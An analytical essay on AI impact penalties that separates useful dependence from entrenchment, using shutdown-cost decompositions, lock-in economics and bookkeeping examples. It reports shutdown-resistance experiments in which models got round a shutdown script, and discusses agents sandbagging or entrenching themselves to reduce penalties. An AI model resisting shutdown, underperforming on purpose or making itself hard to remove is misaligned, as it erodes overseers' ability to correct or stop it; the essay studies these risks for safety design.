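# Separating useful dependence from entrenchment in AI impact penalties

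## Why a penalty on the cost of shutdown also penalises usefulness

An impact penalty is a device from AI safety research for discouraging an AI agent from causing side effects. The agents in question are reward-driven: they choose actions by estimating which will bring in the most of some numerical score, the reward, that their designers have specified. The reward usually covers the task and little else. A robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room earns nothing for steering round a vase, so if the vase stands on the shortest path, the highest-scoring plan goes through it. Designers can add a rule about vases, and then one about cats, but no such list will be complete. An impact penalty tries to cover the unlisted things in one go, by changing what the agent maximises to

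reward − weight × deviation from the baseline.

The baseline is a comparison world, such as one where the agent did nothing or was never deployed. The weight sets how much a side effect counts against progress on the task. A weight of zero removes the penalty, while a very high weight usually makes doing nothing the best plan.

A designer who worries about people losing control of an AI might measure deviation by the shutdown cost, which is how much worse off people are if the AI is turned off now than if it keeps running. An agent penalised for every increase in this cost has a reason to avoid becoming indispensable, but it also has a reason to avoid being useful, since people lose something whenever a good service stops. The problem is whether designers can penalise indispensability without also penalising usefulness.

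### Why the off switch matters

Switching a system off is the remedy for mistakes that nobody foresaw, but a reward-driven agent may have reason to prevent it, because an agent that is off collects no reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this incentive with a small model. A robot is considering an action that has some value to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off; or switch itself off, an outcome worth zero. If the robot takes for granted that the action is good, waiting gains it nothing and loses value whenever the human wrongly intervenes, so the robot does better by disabling the switch unless the human never errs. If the robot is unsure of the action's value and the human is a decent judge, the robot does better by waiting, because the human will stop the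 bad actions and let the good ones through.

The model fixes the value of switching the system off at zero before anyone moves, which is harmless in a game with one round. But suppose a system has been running for ten years, and its work has left people with no other way of doing the job. Switching it off is now much worse than it was at the start, so a perfectly rational human will put up with a good deal of bad behaviour before doing so, even if the system never interferes with the switch.

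Tests of whether AI models comply with shutdown would miss this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" agent, roughly one that accepts correction. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves. The experiments that Thorstad reviews concern the first condition. In the largest, thirteen models worked through maths problems after a warning that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script, and the three most capable got round the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad doubts that this shows much, partly because a follow-up with clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in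 the three models it tested. But a model could pass every test of this kind and still fail the fourth condition if the people entitled to ask for a shutdown can no longer accept its consequences.

### A working switch that nobody can afford to press

Several recent accounts of AI risk describe this situation. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from safety engineering that models an organisation as a controller trying to keep a process within safe bounds. In one of their failure scenarios, the controller recognises that an AI must go offline but will not give the order. The reason may be economic (the organisation earns its revenue through the AI), operational (critical services would stop with it), political (powerful investors resist) or psychological (the decision-makers have staked their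 reputations on the project). The method is designed to generate conceivable failures, so the scenario comes with no estimate of how often it happens.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the most direct account of the organisational version, in which a body keeps its legal authority and its physical access to the machine but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions make interrupting the AI less disruptive. The paper's outline of the capacity to intervene treats the dependence of important functions on the AI and the availability of an independent fallback as separate factors. The paper describes the outline as uncalibrated, but the separation is useful because even a very important function can have a fallback, as a hospital's power supply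 does when the hospital has backup generators.

Governments could face the same bind on a larger scale. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) discusses restraining further AI development rather than switching off existing systems. He expects the most visible costs of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, and he rates this pathway as difficult to reverse. He includes public support under the same heading, since people may oppose restraint because AI has taken over dangerous work or helped with medical breakthroughs. Grouping the two suits his purpose because either one makes it harder for a government to act, but a penalty needs to distinguish them. Barrett and colleagues similarly list "High value of AI, creating dependency" as a single characteristic.

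The effect also appears with ordinary machines. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that people tend to avoid using an emergency stop and let an automated process continue, because stopping it may cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. The paper proposes a second button that suspends the automation for a preset time and leaves it ready to resume. This makes stopping less disruptive without making the machine less useful, which is encouraging, but a pause is only a small part of what shutdown has to cover.

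The United States Department of Defense provided a fuller example in 2026. After a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its model Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the department would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". Users still resisted. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some said they thought Claude was the better model, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Others described the work of switching. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take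 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software, which handles intelligence and targeting, and developers would lose the agents they had built to sift data.

The department did eventually stop. An official confirmed this to the BBC in early October, more than a month after the deadline, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The reason for the delay is unclear. A Georgetown analyst pointed to Claude's deep integration into Maven, but one federal technology chief had also told reporters in March that his agency would go slowly because it expected the dispute to end in a settlement. The order to stop therefore worked but met real friction, and the case doesn't show how much of that friction came from Claude's quality and how much from the difficulty of removing it.

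Another withdrawal that year was immediate. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that a US directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, and that the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. One of the models had been public for three days, which left little time to build anything on it. Anthropic was also acting under a government order, so any reluctance among users did not affect the decision.

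It is not known how often operators leave an AI system running because they depend on it. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, his analysis attributes the failure to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity. That scheme has no obvious category for an operator who had both but could not bear the consequences of stopping the system.

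### An AI that keeps the books

Suppose a firm hands its accounts to an AI. The AI reconciles the bank statements every night, chases late invoices and closes the monthly books in a day, which used to take the staff two weeks. If somebody switches the AI off, the firm loses these services. This part of the loss is the *service benefit*, which is how much better off the firm is with the AI than if it had never had it.

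Five years later, the clerks who used to do the books have moved to other work and forgotten how, and the ledgers are in a format that only the AI can read. Switching the AI off would now leave the firm worse off than it was with its old two-week close, because it couldn't tell who owes it money. The *after-removal loss* is how much worse off the firm would be after switching the AI off than if it had never had the AI. This loss can be negative if the AI leaves a lasting benefit, such as a decade of muddled records sorted into an ordinary spreadsheet.

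Shutdown cost is the sum of the service benefit and the after-removal loss, so a penalty on it is the same regardless of how much each contributes. An excellent AI bookkeeper with clean records and a mediocre one with unreadable records may have the same shutdown cost and therefore incur the same penalty.

The agent could lower its penalty by keeping the ledgers in a standard format and writing a manual for the clerks. The designer hoped for this, and even a light penalty should be enough to produce it, since it barely reduces the reward. After that, though, most of the remaining shutdown cost is service benefit, and the penalty still applies to it. The agent could lower the penalty further by taking four days over the month's accounts instead of one, or by leaving the invoices to somebody else. A smaller weight makes such sandbagging less attractive, but it also makes the penalty too weak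 to stop entrenchment that raises the reward, such as a private file format that speeds up the nightly reconciliation.

Some after-removal loss is unavoidable. People who stop doing a job get worse at it, and a firm that kept its clerks in full practice would be paying both them and the service to do the same work. *Useful dependence* is reliance where ending the service would cause only the loss of its benefit and unavoidable losses of this kind. *Entrenchment* is after-removal loss that could have been avoided while providing about the same benefit. The unreadable ledgers are entrenchment if a standard format would have served as well. The clerks' loss of skill is harder to classify. A practice run each quarter might have preserved enough skill to get the firm through a bad month, or it might have wasted everyone's time, and we can only tell which with evidence about how clerks forget.

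An AI can become entrenched in this sense without intending to. It may have chosen its odd file format because it was quick, without representing the consequences at all. The system doesn't have to be faulty either. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, which discusses regulated financial firms, Shelby (2026) points out that an AI can be accurate, fair, documented and properly overseen and still be a severe liability if an important service depends on one supplier, with no substitute and no rehearsed way of carrying on without it. At the Pentagon, users built many of the workflows that were painful to abandon. This leaves the question of who could have avoided the loss. If the firm's managers sacked the clerks against the AI's advice, the managers could have avoided it, and a penalty on the AI would correct the wrong party.

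The effect of a shutdown also depends on what follows it. *Removal* ends the AI service altogether and leaves the firm with its *outside option*, the best course open to a user who stops. *Replacement* hands the same work to another system or to people, such as a rival AI or an outside bookkeeper. Forgotten skills do serious harm under removal but may hardly matter if a rival AI takes over the next morning, while unreadable ledgers do harm in either case. The *switching cost* is what a user loses in moving to an equally good alternative supplier, so it excludes differences in quality. By this definition, the Pentagon's recertification and rebuilding were switching costs, but Grok's inconsistent answers count under the service benefit of having the better model. The Pentagon case was mainly replacement, although some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel, which is nearer to removal.

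### What each kind of evidence can contribute

The economic theory of lock-in, which concerns suppliers that are hard to leave, can help explain when a satisfied customer and a captive one will behave alike, and what might tell them apart. The suppliers in this theory are firms that set prices and seek profit, so applying it to an AI agent with a designed reward requires justification.

Formal analysis can establish what follows from the definitions, including whether shutdown cost divides cleanly into parts and which comparison worlds a designer would have to know about. It cannot measure how large those parts are in a real firm. Simulated agents, small programs acting in toy worlds, show what the penalties that researchers have built respond to. The experimenter can also get the baseline by rerunning the toy world without the agent, whereas a firm cannot rerun its own history.

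Market data come from real customers with money at stake. They include cases where someone deliberately lowered switching costs, so they help show whether those costs can fall while the service stays as good. However, they mostly concern replacement by a similar product. The closest evidence on removal comes from people who got used to an AI and then lost it, either in experiments or, in one case, at an accounting firm that dropped its software. If their performance falls on the day the AI is removed, they may only be losing the benefit it provided. Showing that they are worse off than if they had never had the AI requires a comparison with similar people who never had it.

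All of this evidence concerns systems that do one job or a few, where other suppliers or skilled people are still available. For an agent that can do most kinds of work, the case has to rest much more on argument than on evidence.

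## Economic theory: lock-in and the value of a good supplier

Economists faced a version of this problem long before AI. A customer may keep renewing a contract with one supplier for ten years because they are content or because they are stuck. Economists separate the two using the idea of switching costs. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that a switching cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Moving a bank account takes paperwork, a new software package takes learning, and a frequent flyer who changes airline gives up progress towards a free trip. These costs don't depend on the quality of the bank, software or airline.

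A customer's actual reluctance to leave will usually reflect quality as well. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the field, keep the two apart by starting with identical sellers, so that any power a seller has over an existing customer must come from the cost of moving. When they let the sellers differ, the difference enters as a separate term. Suppose seller A already has the customer. Serving that customer costs A an amount c_A and would cost its rival B an amount c_B, and the switching cost is s. The most A can charge without losing the customer is c_B + s, which gives it a margin of

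(c_B − c_A) + s.

The part in brackets is A's reward for being more efficient, and s is what A earns from its hold over the customer. The original formula deals with costs, but quality fits in the same way. If the customer would pay 3 more for A's work than for B's, A can charge 3 more, and s is unchanged.

This separation is clean partly because Farrell and Klemperer assume that customers already know how good every seller is. Real customers often don't, and may stay with a brand they like because they don't know the others. Economists treat this as a related but different friction. It may account for part of the 12 to 18 months that one Pentagon contractor expected to spend certifying a replacement for Claude, since certification tests whether the replacement is good enough.

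It also matters whether the customer bears the switching cost once or at every switch. Someone who has learned a second supplier's system can then go back and forth freely, whereas returning rented equipment and hiring another set costs something each time. Customers whose switching costs are mainly learning costs can learn a second system early, while relations with their current supplier are still good. Farrell and Klemperer note that some buyers do pay to use a second supplier to make the first behave.

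### A discount now and a higher price later

Suppose two identical bookkeeping services each spend 10 a year serving a shop. Switching between them costs the shop 4, mostly in staff time spent explaining the accounts again. Neither service can make a binding promise about next year's price.

In the second year, the service the shop already uses can charge just under 14, because its rival can't go below 10 without losing money and the shop would have to pay another 4 to switch. Both services expect this in the first year, when the shop is still free to choose. Whichever wins the contract will make 4 in the second year, so they bid against each other until the first-year price falls to 6. The shop pays 6 and then 14, or 20 in all, which is what two years of service cost to provide.

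The shop would have paid the same total if moving had been free. In this simple case it doesn't need to be far-sighted, because competition between far-sighted sellers protects it. But it is still locked in during the second year, when it can't get its books done for less than 14.

Now suppose that moving is free but one service is better, and the shop values the difference at 4 a year. The better service can charge 14 in both years.

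| | Year 1 price | Year 2 price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical services, free to move | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Identical services, moving costs 4 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| One service better by 4 a year, free to move | 14 | 14 | 28 |

In the second year, the locked-in shop and the satisfied one pay the same price and neither leaves, so an observer who saw only that year couldn't tell them apart. The first year distinguishes them, because a supplier whose only advantage is its hold over old customers has to offer a discount to get new ones, while a better supplier doesn't. The useful evidence therefore comes from customers who haven't yet committed to a supplier. This evidence is weaker when a supplier has to charge everyone the same price.

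### When the discount falls short

The bookkeeping example is close to a best case. Klemperer describes the central question in this literature as how much early competition for customers makes up for locking them in later, and he concludes that it usually does not do so fully. If a printer is cheap and its ink is expensive, the total price may be fair, but people will buy a better printer than they need and then print too little.

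The discount may also never reach the customer. A very low introductory price attracts people who take the offer and leave, so sellers may compete through advertising instead, which uses up the later profit without returning any of it to customers. If a seller has to charge old and new customers the same price, it will set one between what it would charge each group, and a seller with many captive customers will lean towards the higher price. Farrell and Klemperer conclude, mostly from models, that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence on profits, although limited laboratory evidence points the same way.

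The buyer who gets the discount may also not be the one who pays the higher price later. Farrell and Klemperer mention NAPP, a drug company that charged British hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged in the community market that followed from hospital use. The regulator limited the community price to five times the hospital price. That narrows the gap, but the hospitals' discount still doesn't compensate community buyers.

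A supplier can also exploit its hold by letting the service get worse while keeping the price the same. Contracts are bad at preventing this because quality is harder to specify than price. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) gives the example of a government that hires a private company to run a water system for 30 years. The company has a reason to let the pipes decay if renewal is in doubt as the end approaches, and a reason to give consumers worse service if the government signals that it will renew. Competitive bidding at the start doesn't remove either problem.

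### Lock-in as a by-product of good service

The example so far takes the switching cost as given, but in practice it is often a by-product of something that improved the service. Learning the peculiarities of one shop makes an accountant better at that shop's work and also harder to replace.

*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), distinguishes investments in generic assets, which either side could use with other partners, from investments in specific assets, which are worth less outside the relationship. Specific investments make buyer and supplier depend on each other. No contract can cover every eventuality, so when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high, one side may take advantage of the other.

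Economists call this hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 to run, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and cut the payment to a little over $3,500 without losing the printing service, which leaves the owner almost $2,000 a day worse off. If there were no other customer nearby, the publisher could cut the payment to about $2,500, where the owner would do equally well by moving the press elsewhere.

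The owner can also take advantage of the newspaper by inventing a breakdown and demanding more money, because the newspaper can't wait while it finds another press.

None of this requires a monopoly in the usual sense. Many firms may have been willing to install a press, and the hold arises only once it is installed. Klein and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which an asset is scarce but its owner can move it to another user at no cost. The owner may earn a monopoly profit, but not from any investment that ties the parties together. Similarly, a supplier can be valuable without being entrenched if nobody can match it but anyone can leave it. A supplier may also become very hard to leave even though many others could have matched it at the outset.

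Trying to avoid hold-up also has drawbacks. Klein and colleagues expect people who fear it to make fewer specific investments and to keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worthwhile. An impact penalty that covered every switching cost could have a similar effect, because an AI bookkeeper's easiest response would be to learn nothing about the particular firm it worked for.

The remedies economists discuss usually leave the specific investment in place and change who controls it. Newspapers generally own their presses because a day's delay is ruinous and the press has to be close by. Book publishers generally don't, because they can plan ahead and use a press anywhere in the country. Similarly, a firm with an AI bookkeeper might own the notes the AI makes about the firm's accounts, in a form another bookkeeper could use. The AI could then keep learning, and much of what it learned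 would stay with the firm when the AI left.

Williamson also argues that such a cost, even a large one, is informative only if another arrangement would have reduced it. Frictions in dealing with other people are everywhere, so anyone can find one to explain an arrangement after the fact. Likewise, only avoidable losses count as entrenchment.

An antitrust case from the 1960s shows what can happen without this comparison. US government lawyers argued that the bicycle maker Schwinn was restricting its franchised dealers to suppress competition. Williamson, then advising the antitrust authorities, thought the restrictions might instead be preserving the franchise system. The government won in the Supreme Court, but the court effectively reversed the decision a decade later. The reversal suggests that a restriction on leaving or dealing elsewhere is weak evidence of harm by itself, though it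 doesn't prove Schwinn's restrictions were harmless.

### Suppliers that create their own rivals

Customers who expect a supplier to exploit them may stay away, which gives the supplier a reason to weaken its hold over them. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, study a monopolist whose new product is costly for customers to set up. The monopolist would like to promise low prices in later years, but customers may anticipate that it will want to charge more once they have paid for the set-up. If set-up costs are large, the monopolist can raise its profits by committing in advance to face competition later, for example by licensing another firm to make the product (second-sourcing). If set-up costs are small, it can typically earn as much without such a commitment.

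This is one of the more encouraging results for AI impact penalties, because the supplier gives up some of its hold without making its product worse. There can still be a trade-off. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* considers a buyer who keeps open the option of turning to a newcomer. The option can lower the buyer's future costs, but it also lowers the existing supplier's expected profit, which affects its early decisions about investing in capacity.

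A second source can be worth having even if nobody uses it. In *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains*, a firm can buy gas through a pipeline from one powerful seller or buy liquid gas instead. If both cost the same, the firm would never choose the liquid gas. But the pipeline seller has an incentive to promise low prices until the pipeline is finished and then charge as much as it can. Infrastructure for liquid gas gives the firm an alternative when that happens, even though the investment would look like a waste if judged by how often the firm used it.

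### Whether markets get stuck with the worse product

Economists have long disputed whether lock-in can leave an entire market with an inferior product. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. As Farrell and Klemperer recount, Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won through small historical accidents, such as a prominent typing contest won by an especially good typist who happened to use it. He thought it remained dominant despite better layouts, notably Dvorak. Brian Arthur developed the general argument that an early lead can settle the outcome for a long time if a technology improves as more people use it, or becomes more useful to each person as others adopt it.

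Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reject the keyboard story. They argue that keyboards faced vigorous competition at the time, and that the technical evidence for Dvorak is weak or suggests an advantage of perhaps a few per cent. If the advantage is that small, a trained QWERTY typist may be right not to retrain.

Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, goes further and treats switching costs as ordinary frictions, like learning one's way around a new city. He argues that customers should count the cost of learning a new product, and that if this cost keeps them with the old one, staying is efficient. What they already spent learning the old product should not affect the decision, so he accuses David of the sunk-cost fallacy. He also argues that consumers and firms find ways to coordinate a move to better products, and cites the rapid adoption of laptops, DVDs and the iPhone as evidence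 that technology lock-in is rare.

The sunk-cost accusation doesn't apply to Farrell and Klemperer's definition of switching costs, which counts only what the customer would have to spend again. They and Spulber largely agree about that cost. If moving costs 4 and the rival is better by only 3, it makes sense to stay. They disagree more about whether the original choice took the future into account. Klemperer points out that in the 1800s there was clearly a chance that someone would later invent a better keyboard than QWERTY, and that it is hard to see what could have persuaded typists then to wait for it, even if waiting was best for society. The laptop and iPhone examples show that whole markets keep moving, but particular customers can still be stuck.

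Farrell and Klemperer admit that the case studies and statistical work don't settle whether markets choose efficiently. A classification that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed and Spulber summarises is more useful for impact penalties. Outcomes can depend on history because everyone has to start from where they are, or because people made a sensible choice on the information they had, and neither is a failure. The claim that a market is locked in to the wrong technology requires a mistaken choice that somebody could have corrected.

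Farrell and Klemperer apply a similar test to firms. They want policymakers to look closely when a firm with market power chooses switching costs even though compatibility would cost no more. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that rivals' blades would not fit. The AI bookkeeper's unreadable ledgers might fail this test, but its knowledge of the firm's peculiar customers might pass.

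### Applying the theory to an AI agent

Switching costs are defined by the customer's position, so the concept applies whether the supplier is a profit-seeking firm or an agent with a designed reward. The predictions about prices depend on sellers competing for customers and keeping the proceeds. A company that sells AI fits this description well enough, but the agent itself may not set a price, and whether it gains from captive users depends on what it is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for continued use would have something like a seller's motive, while one rewarded only for fast reconciliation would not, though it could still become entrenched by accident.

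The theory of lock-in helps show how much bad behaviour an overseer will tolerate before replacing an AI. A customer with a switching cost of 4 will put up with any loss smaller than 4, whether it comes from errors, disobedience or a higher bill.

It also exposes a problem with penalising an agent for whatever users would lose by switching. When the bookkeeping service charges 14, the shop loses nothing by leaving, because staying costs just as much. If the service charged only 10, the shop would lose 4. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by treating users worse until they would lose almost nothing by leaving, without making it any easier to leave. The penalty needs to measure the cost of moving to a supplier that matches the best service the agent could provide, whatever service it currently chooses to provide.

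The idea of compensation is harder to apply to AI oversight. A buyer who pays 6 now and 14 later knows roughly what the deal is, and the rival's offer limits the loss. It is unclear what would compensate an overseer for being less able to stop a system. That ability is most valuable when the system has a fault nobody foresaw, so the parties can't easily put a price on it in advance. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who are harmed. A firm gets cheap bookkeeping, while its employees or the public bear the harm if managers are unwilling to switch the system off.

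Good service probably compensates for lock-in when the worst a system can do is send an invoice late, since ten years of cheap and accurate accounts may be worth a difficult two weeks at the end. This argument becomes less convincing as the possible harm grows, because the benefits of earlier years don't give the overseer any new way to stop the system.

Second-sourcing applies more directly. An AI company might win customers by publishing its file formats or licensing a competitor, for the reason Farrell and Gallini give. An agent that already has its users and gains nothing from attracting more would lack this incentive, so the designer would have to supply one through the reward. A licensed competitor offering the same model would protect customers against a high price but not against a flaw in the model, because both suppliers would share the flaw.

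This theory is mainly about replacing one supplier with another. Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model assumes that the customer would rather pay the full second-year price than go without, so the cost of going without never affects the outcome. Suppose the shop could do its own books for 16 a year before it hired anyone, but would need to spend 30 after ten years without practice. This loss of skill does not change the cost of switching bookkeeping services, which is still 4, or the second-year price, which is still 14. If the rival disappeared, the remaining service could charge up to 30 instead of 16. But a large improvement in its work could also have raised what the shop was willing to pay, and price data would not distinguish that improvement from the shop's loss of skill.

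Likewise, being able to switch AI bookkeepers overnight doesn't help a shop that loses all of them. Easy switching could even make removal more disruptive. Farrell and Klemperer note that compatibility can increase demand for all suppliers' products. A shop that doesn't fear being trapped by any one AI also has less reason to keep its clerks practised at bookkeeping. It would be well protected if one supplier raised its price or one model was faulty. But if all the available models shared a fault, or an order took them all out of service, the shop would need a way to do the work without them. Like the infrastructure for liquid gas, that alternative might sit unused in every ordinary year.

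## Dividing the cost of shutdown into benefit and lasting loss

To tell an improved service from a loss of skill, a designer needs to know how the shop would be doing if it had never hired anyone. Shutdown cost leaves this out because it compares only how things go with the AI still running and with the AI gone.

Let V_on be how well people can expect to do from today onwards if the AI keeps running, and V_off how well they can expect to do if someone removes it today. Let V_never be how well they could have expected to do from today onwards if they had never had it. Then

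V_on − V_off = (V_on − V_never) + (V_never − V_off).

The left side is the shutdown cost, the first bracket is the service benefit, and the second bracket is the after-removal loss. The equation holds for any value of V_never because V_never cancels out.

V_off covers the recovery after shutdown as well as the initial disruption. If a firm's clerks could relearn their jobs in a month, V_off includes one poor month followed by ordinary ones. It also has to assume that the AI is removed in an orderly way. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an AI driving a car on a highway will probably crash it by doing nothing. If V_off assumed that the AI stopped mid-action like this, it would mostly measure how abrupt the stop was.

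The split is only arithmetic, but *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) contains a similar one. The paper compares what happens after an action with what would have happened under some default, such as giving a patient no treatment. It proves that the difference in expected welfare equals expected benefit minus expected harm, where benefit counts only the cases that turn out better than under the default and harm counts only those that turn out worse. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under either treatment 80 per cent survive, but 10 per cent of patients given the second die when they would have lived untreated. After-removal loss is the same kind of comparison for the period after the AI has gone, where the default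 is never having had the AI.

### Four ways to do the books

Suppose a firm is choosing among four options. We score how well things are going on a scale where a firm that never had an AI bookkeeper would be at 100. Design A is a good AI bookkeeper that keeps the firm's ledgers in a standard format, though the clerks lose some of their skill. Design B uses a private format that makes it slightly faster. Option C is no AI. Design D explains its work and leaves some of it to the clerks, which is slower but teaches them better methods. The numbers are invented.

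| | V_on | V_off | Service benefit | After-removal loss | Shutdown cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard format | 160 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| B: private format | 165 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| C: no service | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: teaches its users | 150 | 120 | 50 | −20 | 30 |

Suppose also that the agent's reward is V_on, so it would choose B without a penalty. The designer subtracts either twice the full shutdown cost or twice the after-removal loss, counting a negative loss as zero.

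| | Score with full shutdown cost penalised | Score with only positive after-removal loss penalised |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 140 |
| B | −65 | 65 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| D | 90 | 150 |

If the penalty covers the full cost of shutdown, doing nothing scores best. It beats even D, which leaves the firm better off both while it runs and after it is removed. If the penalty covers only the loss that remains after removal, D scores best, A comes second, and B scores worse than having no service.

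D may be hard to build. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment on learners using AI assistants and distinguishes uses of AI that replace the learner's thinking from uses that support it. It finds that giving fewer ready-made answers may help preserve learning, but that getting people to do better unaided than those who never had the AI is a further challenge. In this report's terms, it is easier to reduce after-removal loss to zero than to make it negative. An AI bookkeeper might more easily leave a business with better records than with more skilled staff.

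### A lighter penalty that gives the same ranking

The comparison above is unfair to the full-cost penalty, because a weight of 2 is a much harsher setting for one penalty than for the other. If w is the weight on shutdown cost, a design's score is

V_on − w(V_on − V_off) = (1 − w)V_on + wV_off.

If k is the weight on after-removal loss, and the penalty isn't truncated, the score is

V_on − k(V_never − V_off) = V_on + kV_off − kV_never.

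The last term is the same for every design, since nothing the agent does can change how people would have fared without it. It therefore has no effect on the ranking, which depends only on V_on + kV_off. Now divide the full-cost score by (1 − w). As long as w is below 1 this is a positive number, so the order of the designs stays the same, and the result is

V_on + [w/(1 − w)]V_off.

The two penalties therefore rank designs identically when k = w/(1 − w). For example, a weight of 2 on after-removal loss corresponds to a weight of two-thirds on shutdown cost. At those weights, the full-cost penalty gives D 130, A about 113, C 100 and B about 88, while the untruncated after-removal penalty gives D 190, A 140, C 100 and B 65. Both put the designs in the order D, A, C, B, though the gaps between them differ.

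The expression (1 − w)V_on + wV_off is how well people can expect to do if there is a probability w that someone will remove the AI. A full-cost penalty with a weight of 0.1 therefore makes the agent plan as if it had a 10 per cent chance of being removed, and k is the same chance expressed as odds. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest a related way to reduce dependence by making an AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people's interests.

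This result means that when an agent is rewarded for the benefit people actually get, a light penalty on shutdown cost is enough, and the designer can rank any two services without estimating V_never. The agent also loses by sandbagging whenever w is below 1. If it makes its service worse by 10 and leaves V_off unchanged, it saves 10w in penalty but loses 10 in reward.

Even a small weight can also change the choice. In the example, B is best only while w is below one-ninth, because moving from B to A lowers V_on by 5 and raises V_off by 40. A is best between one-ninth and one-quarter, D between one-quarter and five-thirds, and C above five-thirds.

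A real designer won't have this list, and finding a good weight by trial may be harder than the example suggests. Lindner and colleagues describe a common procedure in which the designer starts with a high weight and lowers it until the agent does what the designer wants. They warn that the range of useful weights can be very small, so a single reduction may turn an agent that does nothing into an unsafe one. D makes the range wide here. Without it, C is best for any weight above six-sevenths and B for any weight below one-ninth, so a designer who lowered the weight from 1 to 0.1 in one step would miss A.

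### When the separation changes what the agent does

The equivalence fails at weights of 1 or more. At exactly 1, V_on drops out of the score, so the agent has no incentive to serve people well. Above 1, V_on counts against the agent, so it gains by serving people worse. No weight on after-removal loss has this effect, however large. A designer could easily set the weight above 1 by accident. As Lindner and colleagues note, the weight often also has to convert units, for instance from dollars of disruption into points of reward, so the designer may not know which value is equivalent to 1. They also quote an interpretation of the weight as roughly how wrong the designer suspects the reward is, which would lead a cautious designer to set it high.

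Truncation makes a difference even at low weights. A fifth design, close to a training course, might have V_on and V_off both at 135. Under an untruncated penalty with a weight of 2, the course scores 205 and D scores 190, because the penalty rewards every further improvement in how people would do without the AI. The equivalent full-cost penalty also favours the course. Under a truncated penalty, the course scores 135 and D scores 150, since neither leaves people worse off after removal than if they had never had the AI. A truncated penalty therefore stops pushing the agent towards teaching once there is no after-removal loss left. That seems right if the penalty is only meant to prevent entrenchment, but a designer who also wanted people to learn would have to reward learning separately.

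The measured loss also depends on whether the designer truncates before or after averaging. Suppose removing an AI would leave half of its client firms 30 units better off than if they had never had it, and the other half 10 units worse off. On average the firms gain 10, so truncating the average gives a loss of zero. Truncating for each firm first gives an average loss of 5. The second method follows Richens and colleagues more closely, and it is the better choice if the firms that gain won't compensate the firms that lose.

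Some designers will prefer a hard cap, which forbids any design above a set limit and lets the agent choose freely among the rest. A cap of 70 on shutdown cost allows A, C and D, and the agent picks A. A cap of 10 on after-removal loss leads to the same choice. If A's developers then improve it so that V_on rises to 200 while V_off stays at 90, its after-removal loss is still 10, so the second cap allows the improvement. But its shutdown cost rises to 110, so the first cap forbids it, and the agent would have to hold its service down to 160. The designer could raise the cap to 110, but would have to raise it again after each improvement and would need to know V_never to be sure that the extra shutdown cost came from a better service. Lindner and colleagues explain that a weight can be seen as the price attached to an implied constraint. Here, a cap of 20 on shutdown cost allows only C, which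 the agent also picks when the weight is above five-thirds.

The most common exception is probably a task reward that differs from human benefit. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for closing the month's books by the deadline, whether it takes one day or four. V_on is 160 if it takes one day and 140 if it takes four, and V_off is 90 in both cases. At a weight of only 0.1, the full-cost penalty leaves the fast agent with 43 points and the slow one with 45. The slow agent scores higher at any positive weight, because the reward is the same at either speed and doesn't offset the higher shutdown cost of better service. A penalty on after-removal loss removes this incentive to work slowly, though it doesn't make the agent faster. The penalty is equal for both agents, since removing either would leave the firm 10 below where it would have been.

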